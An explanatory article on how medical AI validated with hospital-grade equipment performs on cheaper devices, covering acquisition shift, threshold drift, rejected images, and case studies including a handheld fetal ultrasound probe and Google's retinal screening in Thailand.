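# Who bears the risk when AI is validated on premium data but deployed on cheap equipment

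## How a model is validated, and who is involved

Developers of AI tools that read medical images or transcribe speech usually measure accuracy with good equipment, but clinics, charities and companies often run the tools on cheaper devices. In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026) trained a model to measure the fetal head on scans from hospital ultrasound machines, a class of equipment that costs $50,000 to $200,000, and then ran it on images from a $1,350 handheld probe. Its average error was 2.34 mm on the hospital scans and 16.12 mm on the handheld ones, though part of that gap comes from the reference measurement they used. Clinicians use head size to date a pregnancy, and the date guides decisions such as when to induce labour.

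Cheap equipment here means anything that falls short of the equipment used to produce the accuracy figures. It includes X-ray machines and retinal cameras a generation old, phone cameras used to photograph moles, handheld ultrasound probes priced at $700 to $5,000, microphones in low-end phones, and weak connections that carry images or voices to a server. *Deploying medical AI in low-resource settings* (Al-Ganad, Al-Shahdhi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 44 studies from low- and middle-income countries, describes unstable electricity, intermittent internet and outdated hardware as common obstacles. Rich countries have cheap equipment too. The handheld probe in the fetal-head experiment came from a study at a single obstetric clinic in Georgia, in the United States.

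### The steps of a validation

Validation means measuring a finished model's accuracy on cases not used to train it, by comparing its answers with ones the testers trust. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a 2024 methods paper, warns that readers may wrongly take "validated" as a sign of approval for clinical use.

Testers begin by collecting inputs. They can recruit people and record new images or speech (a prospective study), or use what a hospital has already stored (a retrospective study). Stored images cost far less. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 903 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by August 2024. Of these summaries, 505 reported a clinical performance study. Only 246 of those named the study's design, and 193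 of the 246 studies were retrospective. The scans behind the fetal-head model are typical of a stored collection. Experienced sonographers at one hospital in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, took all 1,334 images, from 551 women, using two GE Voluson scanner models.

Next the testers choose a reference standard, the answer that counts as correct when they score the model. This can be a biopsy for a skin lesion, a joint reading by several eye specialists for a retinal photograph, or a careful human transcript for speech. Experts do not always agree on the answer. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a test in which seven expert radiologists labelled the same 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, and all seven agreed on 52 of them.

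Validation can miss errors when the experts read the same image as the model. If blur has erased a lesion, both the experts and the model will miss it, and the model's score will not drop. This is common in at least one field, AI that looks for inflammation at the root of a tooth. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, an October 2026 review, covers 44 studies in that field. Roughly four in five either scored the model against a reading of the same image or did not state the reference. Six used an independent reference suited to the task.

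Once the reference is in place, the testers run the model on every input and record its output. Images rarely arrive in the size and format the model expects, so somebody has to choose how to crop, shrink or convert them.

Most of these models produce a score, say between 0 and 1, but a clinic needs a decision. So the testers choose an operating threshold, the score above which the tool reports "refer" or "positive". A low threshold catches more sick people but also sends more healthy people to appointments they do not need. Anyone who chooses the threshold after seeing the test results can pick the one that makes the tool look best. Researchers often leave out how they chose the threshold, according to *TRIAGE*, a February 2026 review of how evidence for diagnostic AI should be reported.

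The last step is the report. In *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025) set out what a complete report contains, after consulting more than 240 researchers, clinicians and other stakeholders. Several entries in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* are directly relevant to cheap equipment: the manufacturer and model of the devices that captured the data, how the data were prepared, the expertise users need, how unclear results were handled, and whether the testers set their threshold in advance. With these details, a reader can tell whether a clinic's camera resembles the one in the study. The guideline is not binding, and public summaries of authorised devices often contain much less. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled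 Medical Devices* covers 691 devices and found test site locations for 127 of them.

### What the figures count

Suppose a clinic photographs the eyes of 1,000 people with diabetes, and 100 of them have damage that needs a specialist. The tool flags 90 of the 100, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 90%. It clears 810 of the other 900, so its specificity, the share of non-cases it clears, is also 90%. The remaining 90 are referred unnecessarily, and they make up half of the 180 people the tool refers. If only 20 in 1,000 people had the damage, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 18 correct referrals and 98 unnecessary ones.

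Both percentages are less precise when fewer people are tested. If a test set contains 20 true cases and the tool finds 18, the sensitivity is again 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Van Calster and colleagues recommend, as a rule of thumb, at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller of the two groups. Among the FDA-cleared devices whose summaries gave a sample size, the median was 300. If one person in ten had the condition, a test set of that size would include 30 true cases, unless the developer had added extra sick people.

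Developers often prefer a figure that does not depend on the threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the AUC or c-statistic) is the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case. If two sick people score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy people score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the sick person scores higher in five of the six possible sick-healthy pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A threshold of 0.35 would flag both sick people and one healthy one.

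Now suppose a dimmer camera halves every score. The order of the five people stays the same, so the AUROC does too. But the two sick people now score 0.45 and 0.2, and with the threshold still at 0.35, the tool misses one of them. Sensitivity drops from 100% to 50%. Among real products, Windecker and colleagues found some authorised devices with a high AUROC but very low sensitivity or specificity.

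Speech recognition has its own measure, word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken. If a caller says "please send the nurse to the house by the river" and the transcript reads "please send a nurse to house by the river now", there is one substitution, one missing word and one added word against ten spoken words, a rate of 30%. Because every word counts the same, the rate would be only 10% if the software wrote "purse" for "nurse" and got the rest right, even though the message would be useless.

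### Why test sets come from well-equipped places

Price (2019), in *Medical AI and Contextual Bias*, explains American developers' reliance on large academic hospitals largely by where the records are. A developer needs stored electronic data, staff to clean it and lawyers to clear its use, and these hospitals had all three first. In 2008 only about 10% of US hospitals had electronic health records. More than 500 medical AI studies have drawn on one public collection, MIMIC, which holds the records of patients at a single Boston hospital. A famous hospital's name also helps to sell the product. Price adds that developers may expect data from top hospitals to help with regulatory approval, lawsuits and insurers' payments, although no law requires such data. Developers can rely on these hospitals without acting in bad faith, because village clinics often haven't stored their images.

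Public datasets also skew toward wealthy countries. About three quarters of the abdominal CT collections in *State of abdominal CT datasets*, an August 2026 review, come from the United States, Canada and Europe, mostly from scanners by GE, Siemens, Philips and Toshiba. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty*, from the same month, cites a review of 110 MRI datasets that found none from a low- or middle-income country. Ultrasound, the imaging that small clinics can best afford, gets little attention in the public competitions where research teams compare their models. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) found that ultrasound's share of competition tasks was about a sixth of its share of actual imaging use in the United States, while MRI's share of tasks was more than four times its share of use.

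*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* counted 192 datasets used to validate commercial eye-image tools, 48 of them from low- and middle-income countries. Country is only a rough guide to equipment, though, since a private hospital in Delhi may own a better camera than a rural practice in the US. Of the 192 datasets, 87 were existing public ones, so developers are partly testing on the same images as one another.

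For speech models, the equivalent of the hospital archive is recordings of people reading aloud. LibriSpeech, a long-standing public benchmark, consists of audiobooks read by volunteers. They usually record in a quiet room, and no other speakers interrupt them and no weak signal cuts them off.

### One result, one combination

A validation result applies to a particular model, used on particular devices by particular operators for a particular population. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated, and they call a single outside test "only a snapshot". One of their examples is a model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays. On a random test split its AUROC was 0.78. When the researchers compared fracture cases with non-fracture cases of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, it fell to 0.67. When they also matched the cases on hospital details, including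 the make and model of the scanner, it fell to 0.52, hardly better than chance. Much of the model's apparent accuracy had come from the circumstances of the scan, such as which scanner was used, and a clinic with one machine does not have that variation.

A model may also perform worse when it receives better measurements than it had in training, because any difference from the training data can cause errors. Its predictions can also become less accurate with time alone. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, was applied to a British and Irish series of patients from 2001 to 2011. At the start, its average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, its average predicted risk was 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUROC did not steadily decline over those years.

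*When AI that Works in Delhi Fails in Sonipat*, by the radiologist Datta, describes a private hospital in Delhi that builds a chest X-ray model with 95% accuracy on its test data. A rural health centre then runs the model on an older machine, for patients with a different burden of lung disease, and has no radiologist to check the reports. The reports are so bad that the project shuts down. Datta calls this "not a completely hypothetical scenario", so it is better read as an illustration than as a documented failure.

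Van Calster and colleagues recommend local validation, which means testing the model with the equipment, staff and patients of the place that will use it before anyone relies on it. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators agree on common principles, makes similar recommendations. Its *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) calls for test data that represent the intended environment and measurement inputs, and for tests of the person and the tool working together.

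### The parties

The developer is the company, laboratory or institute that builds the model and states what it can do. That statement includes the input specification, which lists the devices and input qualities the tool is approved for. The IMDRF includes "acceptable inputs" in its list of things users need to know. The deployer is the clinic, health service, company or charity that uses the tool on people, generally with whatever equipment it already owns or can afford.

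Tests often leave out the operator, the nurse or health worker who holds the probe or lines up the camera. Of the 717 radiology devices in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, a November 2025 review, 56 had been tested with a human in the loop. Developers can also design tools that require less skill from the operator. AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age*, a radiology news report, describes a model trained on "blind sweeps", in which the operator moves the probe across the abdomen without looking for a particular view. In Chicago and Nairobi, with novices among the operators, its average error was 4.2 days, compared with 4.5 days for the standard clinical assessment.

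The patient, whom the result concerns, seldom knows which machine took the image or which machines the developer tested the model on. In speech recognition the user is also the operator, since they hold the phone and speak into it. A funder, such as an aid agency, a foundation or a health ministry, pays for the programme, and its budget may determine which probe or handset the deployer buys. One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, a charity may both fund and run a screening programme.

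The regulator decides which tools may be sold as medical devices. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries on 15 October 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Each newly authorised version of a product is a separate entry. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, report that FDA clearance often opens the way to sales in other countries, including poorer ones. They could link only 34 of the devices they studied to a registered trial, and 23 of those trials took place solely in the United States.

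## How a cheaper device changes what the model receives

A handheld ultrasound probe and a hospital machine can scan the same fetus on the same day and give a model two very different images. This is an example of acquisition shift, in which the device or the way someone uses it changes the model's input while the person or scene stays the same.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) defines acquisition shift using three variables. Z is the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly, X is the image a device makes of it, and Y is the answer the model should give, such as a diagnosis. Acquisition shift is a change in P(X | Z), the probability of each possible image given a particular anatomy. When a clinic replaces its retinal camera with a cheaper one, its patients' eyes and diagnoses stay the same and only the photographs change.

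Other things can change between the test and the clinic. If the clinic's patients are older or come from a different ethnic group, the anatomy differs (population shift, a change in P(Z)). If the disease is rarer there, P(Y) changes (prevalence shift). Annotation shift, a change in P(Y | X), occurs when two hospitals label the same image differently, perhaps because one uses senior radiologists and the other trainees. A disease may also affect the body differently in different places, which Castro and colleagues call manifestation shift. Doctors sometimes redefine a disease. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of sepsis, whose criteria moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure, so older records apply the label to a different group of patients.

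These shifts require different repairs. If only the prevalence has changed and the clinic knows the new rate, a developer can correct for it with simple arithmetic. Annotation shift may require experts to relabel the images. For acquisition shift, developers usually try to make the new images resemble the old ones, for example by matching their size and brightness.

Several shifts often happen at once. Castro and colleagues describe a brain-tumour model trained on research scans, mostly of older patients, from a strong 3-tesla MRI scanner. Hospitals then use the model with ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners. The weaker magnet changes the images, and a different mix of patient ages changes the brain anatomy they show. If accuracy fell, the hospitals could not tell from the drop alone which change had caused it.

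Testers can also create a mismatch by leaving out noisy or low-contrast scans before a test. This has much the same effect as acquisition shift, because the clinic's images will be worse than the test's. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (Luo and Wang, 2026) pooled 14 studies of AI that looks for macular degeneration, an eye disease of older people. Most of the studies had excluded photographs too poor to grade.

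### From the lens to the file

The lens and sensor affect the image first. A camera with a narrow view, or one that is hard to line up, can miss part of the retina. Blur spreads each point of light over several pixels, so a small lesion fades into its surroundings. Noise adds random specks, which can hide a lesion or look like one. In ultrasound, Gao and colleagues attribute the lower contrast and extra noise of portable probes to weaker processors and fewer transducer elements, the parts that send and receive sound.

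Next, software turns the sensor's signal into a picture. Phones adjust colour balance, contrast and sharpness before they save a photograph, and each manufacturer does it differently. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026) tested a model that estimates how cloudy a liquid is from a phone photograph. The researchers controlled the lighting, but when they moved the model from a Samsung phone to a Huawei phone, its estimates still had a bias that depended on the phone. Rotating the Huawei images to match the Samsung ones improved some results but left most of the bias. The researchers suggest sensor response, optics, exposure and image processing as possible causes, but did not test each one separately.

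Developers can try to remove colour differences before the model runs. *TLNM* (2026), which presents a model that finds and numbers teeth in phone photographs, corrected the colour balance of every image and trained on photographs from varied phones. Accuracy was higher on photographs from outside the project than on its own. However, the outside photographs may have been easier, with teeth in clearer view, and the paper did not measure how much the colour correction contributed. A phone's processing can also alter the shade of a lesion in photographs of skin.

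A clinic with a slow connection may compress its images before sending them, and JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice. *Training-Time Optical Priors for Wireless Capsule Endoscopy Classification* (2026) measured the effect on images from a capsule endoscope, a small camera that the patient swallows. A standard model's AUROC fell from 0.751 on the original images to 0.718 after heavy compression. Weak and moderate random noise lowered it only slightly, to 0.744 and 0.738, but the strongest noise lowered it to 0.593.

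The researchers also built a version that receives an extra map of where blood is likely to be. It did better than the standard model on the original images (0.797), and compression did not lower its score (0.798). It did worse than the standard model at every noise level, falling to 0.492 at the strongest, which is no better than guessing. The software calculates the blood map pixel by pixel from the image, so noise in the image also corrupts the map. A design that protects a model from one defect can therefore make it more vulnerable to another. The defects were simulated and the results come from a single training run, so the figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect on any real camera.

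Finally, the image has to be resized to fit the model's input. Shrinking a large X-ray can erase small nodules, and forcing a tall picture into a wide frame distorts its shapes. Audio goes through similar steps, starting with a microphone instead of a lens, and an ordinary telephone line removes the higher frequencies of a voice.

Some of these changes are easy to notice. A tool can reject a blurred photograph, as a retinal screening tool did in clinics in Thailand. But a change in colour processing or sharpening can leave a picture looking normal, and the tool then gives its answer without flagging a problem.

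### How a shift can hide

Suppose a screening model gives each person a score. The scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 for healthy people and 2.5 for people with the disease, and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The developer sets the operating threshold halfway between the means, at 1.25. Each mean is then 1.25 standard deviations from the threshold, so sensitivity and specificity are both 89%. The AUROC is 96%.

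Now a clinic uses a device that lowers every score by 0.5. The mean score for people with the disease drops to 2.0, only 0.75 above the threshold, and sensitivity falls to 77%. The mean for healthy people drops to −0.5, and specificity rises to 96%. As with the dimmer camera, the AUROC does not change, remaining at 96%.

If 100 people in 1,000 have the disease, the model used to miss 11 of them and now misses 23. The clinic sees only that referrals have fallen from about 185 to about 113, which might seem like good news. The model would have referred almost the same number if the device had stayed the same and the disease had become ten times rarer. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes this ambiguity and warns that the usual correction for a change in prevalence assumes nothing else has changed. Images in daily use arrive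 without a confirmed diagnosis, so the clinic has no quick way to find out which change caused the drop.

A uniform shift is easy to correct once someone has found it. Moving the threshold to 0.75 brings sensitivity and specificity back to 89%. Lost information is harder to recover. If both means stay the same but noise from the device widens the standard deviations from 1 to 1.5, sensitivity and specificity fall to 80%, the AUROC falls to 88%, and no threshold will restore the original performance.

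*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes hidden shifts of this kind in breast screening. The researchers set the threshold of a cancer-detection model on 3,221 cases from one make of mammography scanner, at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity. They then ran the model on cases from three other makes. The AUROC held up on all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed. On one of the scanners, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.295. Adjusting that scanner's scores to match the original distribution raised the index to 0.651. About 250 cases were enough for the adjustment, and it required no diagnoses.

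The scanner with the large drop was in Hungary and the other three were in Britain, so the patients differed too. Because the repair matches score distributions, it goes wrong if the disease really has become rarer or more common. Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a software update that sharpened the images from an existing scanner, and the balance shifted abruptly.

Thresholds can fail to carry over even between hospitals that use the same manufacturer's scanners. *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system* describes thresholds chosen to catch at least 90% of cases in one data set and then applied to others. Sensitivity ranged from 74% to 97%, and specificity from 37% to 76%.

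Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. They trained seven standard image-recognition networks on each of four large public collections of chest X-rays, three American and one Spanish, and tested every network on the other collections without changing its thresholds. One network, trained on X-rays from a government research hospital in Maryland, had an AUROC of 0.914 on X-rays from the same source and a slightly lower 0.882 on the Spanish ones. On the Spanish X-rays, however, its specificity fell from 0.755 to 0.175 and its sensitivity rose from 0.808 to 0.982. The network assigned most disease labels to most images, as if every score had gone up.

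The problem did show up in the AUROC when the researchers trained the same type of network on the Spanish X-rays and ran it on X-rays from a Californian hospital. The AUROC fell from 0.941 to 0.642.

These figures mix several kinds of shift. The collections came from different machines and patients, and software had extracted most of the labels from radiologists' reports, using methods that varied from place to place. The mix of diseases also differed, with collapsed lung appearing 1,556 times in the Maryland images the researchers used and 48 times in the Spanish ones. Rafferty and Rajan also trained a model to guess which collection an X-ray came from, and it was right almost every time. So the images contain marks of their origin that a network can learn, but the experiment cannot show how much of the loss came from equipment.

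### Two retinal cameras in São Paulo

*From Canon to Nikon* (Tang, 2026) studied images from 8,524 patients at three outpatient eye centres in São Paulo between 2010 and 2020. Staff took about 65% of the images with a Canon CR-2 and the rest with a Nikon NF5050, both desktop cameras. A refurbished Canon costs about R$95,000 and a refurbished Nikon about R$35,000, according to two online listings that Tang cites.

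Retinal specialists had judged each photograph on focus, lighting, artefacts and image field, meaning whether it showed the required part of the retina. They found 8.8% of the Canon images and 18.6% of the Nikon images inadequate, meaning they failed on at least one of the four. Almost all the difference came from image field, where 4.8% of Canon images and 15.8% of Nikon images failed. The Nikon images were slightly better on focus and lighting. The camera's optics could explain why more Nikon images missed part of the retina, but so could the way staff positioned patients.

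Tang then trained simple classifiers for 12 tasks using only Canon images and tested them on Nikon ones. RETFound-Green, a network already trained on 75,000 retinal photographs, converted each image into a list of numbers for the classifiers, and Tang left that network unchanged. The table gives AUROCs for five of the tasks, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Condition | Canon | Nikon |
|---|---|---|
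| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.940 (0.916–0.963) | 0.946 (0.932–0.957) |
| Macular oedema | 0.952 (0.928–0.975) | 0.952 (0.931–0.965) |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 0.976 (0.961–0.987) | 0.909 (0.857–0.948) |
| Hypertensive retinopathy | 0.864 (0.809–0.909) | 0.690 (0.635–0.745) |
| Haemorrhage | 0.804 (0.670–0.891) | 0.569 (0.451–0.716) |

The same change of camera did not affect detection of diabetic retinopathy, but it badly damaged detection of haemorrhage (bleeding in the retina) and hypertensive retinopathy (damage from high blood pressure). The evidence is stronger for hypertensive retinopathy. Tang tried five types of classifier at four image sizes, and the AUROC for this condition fell by about 0.10 or more in all 20 combinations. The confidence intervals for haemorrhage are wide and overlap slightly, and with one type of classifier the AUROC fell only from 0.785 to 0.749. Tang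 suggests that detecting both conditions may depend more on colour and optics, but did not test this. Larger images did not reliably improve detection.

A separate task, grading the severity of diabetic retinopathy, shows how a developer who can test on only one camera can choose a model that transfers badly to another. Tang measured how closely each classifier's grades agreed with the specialists' grades, where 1 is perfect agreement. The classifier that did best on Canon images scored 0.692 on them and 0.527 on Nikon images. Another type of classifier scored slightly lower on Canon images, at 0.662, but scored 0.716 on Nikon images.

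The steady AUROC for diabetic retinopathy is encouraging, but it does not show that a clinic could keep the same threshold. Tang did not report sensitivity or specificity, so a shift like the one in the example above could have occurred without appearing in the reported results.

Tang also acknowledges that the study cannot separate the effect of the camera from that of image quality. The Nikon images were more often inadequate, and some or all of the loss may come from those images rather than from how the Nikon renders a good photograph. The two cameras also photographed different groups of patients, so differences between the patients may explain some of the gap.

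### A hospital-trained model on a handheld probe

Gao and colleagues' fetal-head study comes closer to isolating the device's effect. The same sonographer scanned each woman with the $1,350 probe and the hospital machine on the same day, so the fetus had not grown between the two measurements. The model outlines the head, fits an ellipse to the outline and calculates the ellipse's perimeter.

The head circumference errors of 2.34 mm on the benchmark and 16.12 mm on the handheld probe are not directly comparable. The benchmark covers pregnancies from about 13 to 40 weeks, while the women scanned with the handheld probe were in the third trimester, when the head is larger and the same percentage error amounts to more millimetres. The 16.12 mm error was 5.2% of the average head circumference, 312 mm.

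Part of the difficulty was the shape of the images. The model takes images one and a half times as wide as they are tall, but the probe's images are taller than they are wide. Resizing them to fit squashes the head by a factor of about 2.3 in one direction, so the ellipse comes out too small. With this method, the average error was 49.45 mm, and the model underestimated the size of every head. Keeping the proportions and filling the empty space with blank borders reduced the error to 16.59 mm, and a second pass, zoomed in on the head, reduced it to 16.12 mm.

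Gao and colleagues attribute about a third of the accuracy loss to preprocessing, but their figures suggest it caused a larger share of the loss under naive resizing. Naive resizing gave an error 47 mm above the benchmark, and the better method removed 33 mm of that, or about 70%. The remaining 16.12 mm was measured with the better method, so squashing the image explains none of it. A clinic that used naive resizing would probably have blamed the probe for an error caused by the software.

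The reference standard accounts for some of the rest. Gao and colleagues compared the model's measurements with the hospital record, which came from a different machine. They also traced the skull by hand on the handheld images. The model's error was 10.48 mm against those tracings, about a third lower than against the hospital record. For ten patients, they also had the sonographer's measurement on the handheld image. It differed from the hospital record by 14.38 mm on average, more than the model's 12.69 mm in the same patients.

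The model may still account for some of the disagreement with the hospital record. Two sonographers who measure the same image usually agree to within 4.9%. The hand tracings were that close to the hospital record in 16 of 18 patients, but the model's estimates were that close in only 10. The tracings may look more accurate than they are, because the person who drew them was not an expert and could see the hospital figure.

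The researchers then tried fine-tuning, which here meant continuing the model's training on a small number of images from the probe. They trained on 2, 4, 8, 16 or 27 images and tested on a patient the model had not seen. Training on two images raised the error against the tracings from 9.49 mm to 11.79 mm and made errors of more than 40 mm almost twice as common. From two images upward, the error against the hospital record fell by about 0.75 mm each time the number of images doubled, but no amount of fine-tuning was significantly better than leaving the model alone. The best result, with 16 images, was an improvement of 1.37 mm, with a confidence interval from 0.51 mm worse to 3.25 mm better. With so few patients, the study could reliably detect only improvements of about 3 mm or more.

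A much simpler repair brought the model's measurements closer to the sonographer's. On the ten images that the sonographer had also measured, the model's figure was always smaller, by 8.12 mm on average. Adding a constant, which the researchers calculated from the other patients each time, cut the disagreement to 3.49 mm, about as close as one sonographer comes when measuring the same image twice. The same approach raised the error against the hospital record from 15.74 mm to 17.43 mm, because those differences were scattered in both directions. A constant can correct only a steady offset, as a new threshold can in the screening example.

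The study analysed only 18 patients, at one clinic in Georgia, with one operator and one model of probe. The researchers had 28 usable pairs of scans but excluded ten because the hospital figure did not match the image, which they attributed to record-keeping errors. With so few patients and more than a third of the pairs excluded, 16.12 mm is a rough estimate for this probe, not a figure for cheap ultrasound in general.

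### When the cheaper device does as well

Trained sonographers can get good measurements from portable probes. Gao and colleagues cite research in which sonographers using these probes estimated the length of pregnancy to within one or two days of estimates from hospital machines. But images that are good enough for a sonographer can still differ from those a model learned from.

A device's price is a poor predictor of how well a model will work with its recordings. *Fifteen Years of Child-Centered Long-Form Recordings* (Peurey, Lavechin and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that uses small recorders worn by children to study how families talk. Software then labels the voices as the child, other children, women or men. In a laboratory test, researchers played the same ten minutes of audio to two USB recorders that looked identical. The software's F-score, which combines how many voices it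 found with how often it was right, was 68% with the $14 recorder and 45% with the $21 one. The LENA recorder, a specialist device that costs $200 to $400 and uses its own software, scored 67%.

The analysis is unpublished and does not cover how much two copies of the same recorder might differ, but it does show that a buyer cannot judge a recorder by its casing or price. Peurey and colleagues list built-in noise removal as one possible hazard, since it may clean up the sound for human listeners but produce audio unlike anything in the software's training data.

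Phones do well in some medical tasks too. In Luo and Wang's review of macular degeneration, studies with smartphone-based cameras had about the same sensitivity as studies with desktop cameras. Specificity was lower with smartphones, but only two studies used them, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

The clearest case where the device made little difference is a reader for lateral-flow tests, the strips used in home COVID-19 testing. In *An AI-powered smartphone application for universal and standardized reading and interpretation*, Bermejo-Peláez, Darias and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 22,576 photographs of 17 kinds of test, taken with more than 20 models of phone, from basic to expensive. For three COVID-19 tests, several phones had photographed the same strips, which allowed a direct comparison. The researchers found no systematic difference in accuracy between phones on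 any of the three tests (p = 0.71, 0.11 and 0.47), though two phones each stood out from the others on one test.

Several choices probably helped. The app shows an outline so that the user lines up the strip correctly, and asks the user to check the focus. The software then crops the picture to the bands. The training photographs came from many phones, and the researchers also varied the brightness and colour of the images at random during training. Reading a strip is also simpler than finding a small lesion, since the model only has to detect a line in a known place.

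Every phone had a camera of at least 12 megapixels, so the result does not cover the oldest and cheapest handsets. Finding no difference also does not prove that the phones are equivalent, especially with only three kinds of strip. A new kind of test hurt performance far more than a new phone did. When the researchers left one malaria test out of the training data, the AUROC for detecting its second band was 0.727, and specificity was 55%. Blood had stained the background of that strip, and a better phone would have photographed the stains just as clearly.

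## Rejected images and lost connections

If a photograph is too dark for the tool to judge, or the connection drops before the photograph arrives, the tool gives no answer to score, and researchers often leave that patient out when they calculate accuracy.

The rejection rate is the share of inputs the tool rejects because their quality is too low. When the tool rejects a photograph, the nurse knows that the patient has no result and can take another photograph or send the patient to a specialist. A silent error is a wrong output that carries no sign that the input was poor, so nobody knows to follow it up. Examples are a "no disease" result from a photograph in which blur has hidden the damage, and a fluent transcript with the wrong drug name.

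Developers decide how often their tool rejects images. Google's tool for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, scores each photograph from 0 to 1 on whether it is good enough to grade, and the developers choose the cut-off. A stricter cut-off leads to more rejected photographs and fewer silent errors.

### Google's retinal tool in Thailand

When Google began testing the tool in Thailand, the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, half of them in Bangkok. The health ministry had set up a national screening programme in 2013 to reach at least 60% of people with diabetes in each region, but it reached fewer than half each year. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and the results could take up to ten weeks.

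The first study, *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2018), used stored photographs of 7,517 patients from all 13 health regions. It compared the tool with the 13 people who normally graded the images. For moderate or worse retinopathy, the tool's sensitivity was 97.0% and the graders' was 74.0%. Specificity was 95.7% for the tool and 98.2% for the graders.

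Those figures come from 25,326 gradable images. The researchers started with 29,943 and excluded 4,595 (about 15%) that the tool, the local grader or both had rated ungradable. The tool rejected 3,356 images (11.2%) and the graders 2,830 (9.5%).

Retinal specialists then looked at a sample of the images on which the tool and the grader disagreed about quality. Of 603 that the tool had refused and the grader had accepted, the specialists called 547 (91%) ungradable, so most of the tool's disputed refusals were reasonable. Of 379 that the tool had accepted and the grader had refused, they called 224 ungradable. Accepted images that experts cannot read are the most likely to produce errors that go unnoticed.

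Google's researchers then watched nurses use the tool on patients. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes their observations and interviews at 11 clinics over eight months. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the tool rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. That is roughly twice the share it had rejected in the stored collection.

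Under the study's original rules, a patient with a refused image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some patients had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a refused photograph showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes lost time trying to retake or edit it. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the researchers changed the rules during the study so that eye specialists reviewed refused images alongside the patient's records before deciding whether the patient needed to travel. The tool did help some nurses. Beede, the lead researcher, told MIT Technology Review about one who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with it.

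The field research ran alongside a larger accuracy study at nine primary care sites, which lasted from December 2018 to March 2020. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, considered 7,940 patients and included 7,651. For vision-threatening disease, the tool had an accuracy of 94.7% and a specificity of 95.4%. Its sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked every image as a safeguard. This is good evidence that the tool can match specialists in ordinary clinics. But the study excluded anyone whose eyes staff could not photograph at all, and Google helped to fund it.

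In the same study, 2,412 patients (31.5%) were referred. That figure includes referrals for retinopathy, macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina), poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it does not show how many people were referred only because a photograph had failed. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician reports that the tool rejected between 8% and 39% of images in this study, but does not explain whether the range covers different clinics or different periods. A health ministry that used only the 94.7% figure to plan specialist appointments would provide far too few.

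### Licensing, and a report from India

In October 2024, Google announced that it would license the model to companies in India and Thailand (HIT Consultant, 2024). Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* names them as Forus Health, AuroLab and Perceptra. They were to seek local approvals and aim for 6 million screenings over ten years, free to patients. Perceptra's share is about 1 million screenings in Thailand (Wang, 2025, *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy*). By March 2026, the model had supported more than a million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia (Hassidim and Chou, 2026, *Google Research at The Check Up*). Thailand also plans to expand AI retinal screening more generally. In a press release carried by the news site Sanook (2026) on 6 November 2026, the health ministry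 and the drug company Bayer set a goal of raising the number of people screened from 2 million to 4 million.

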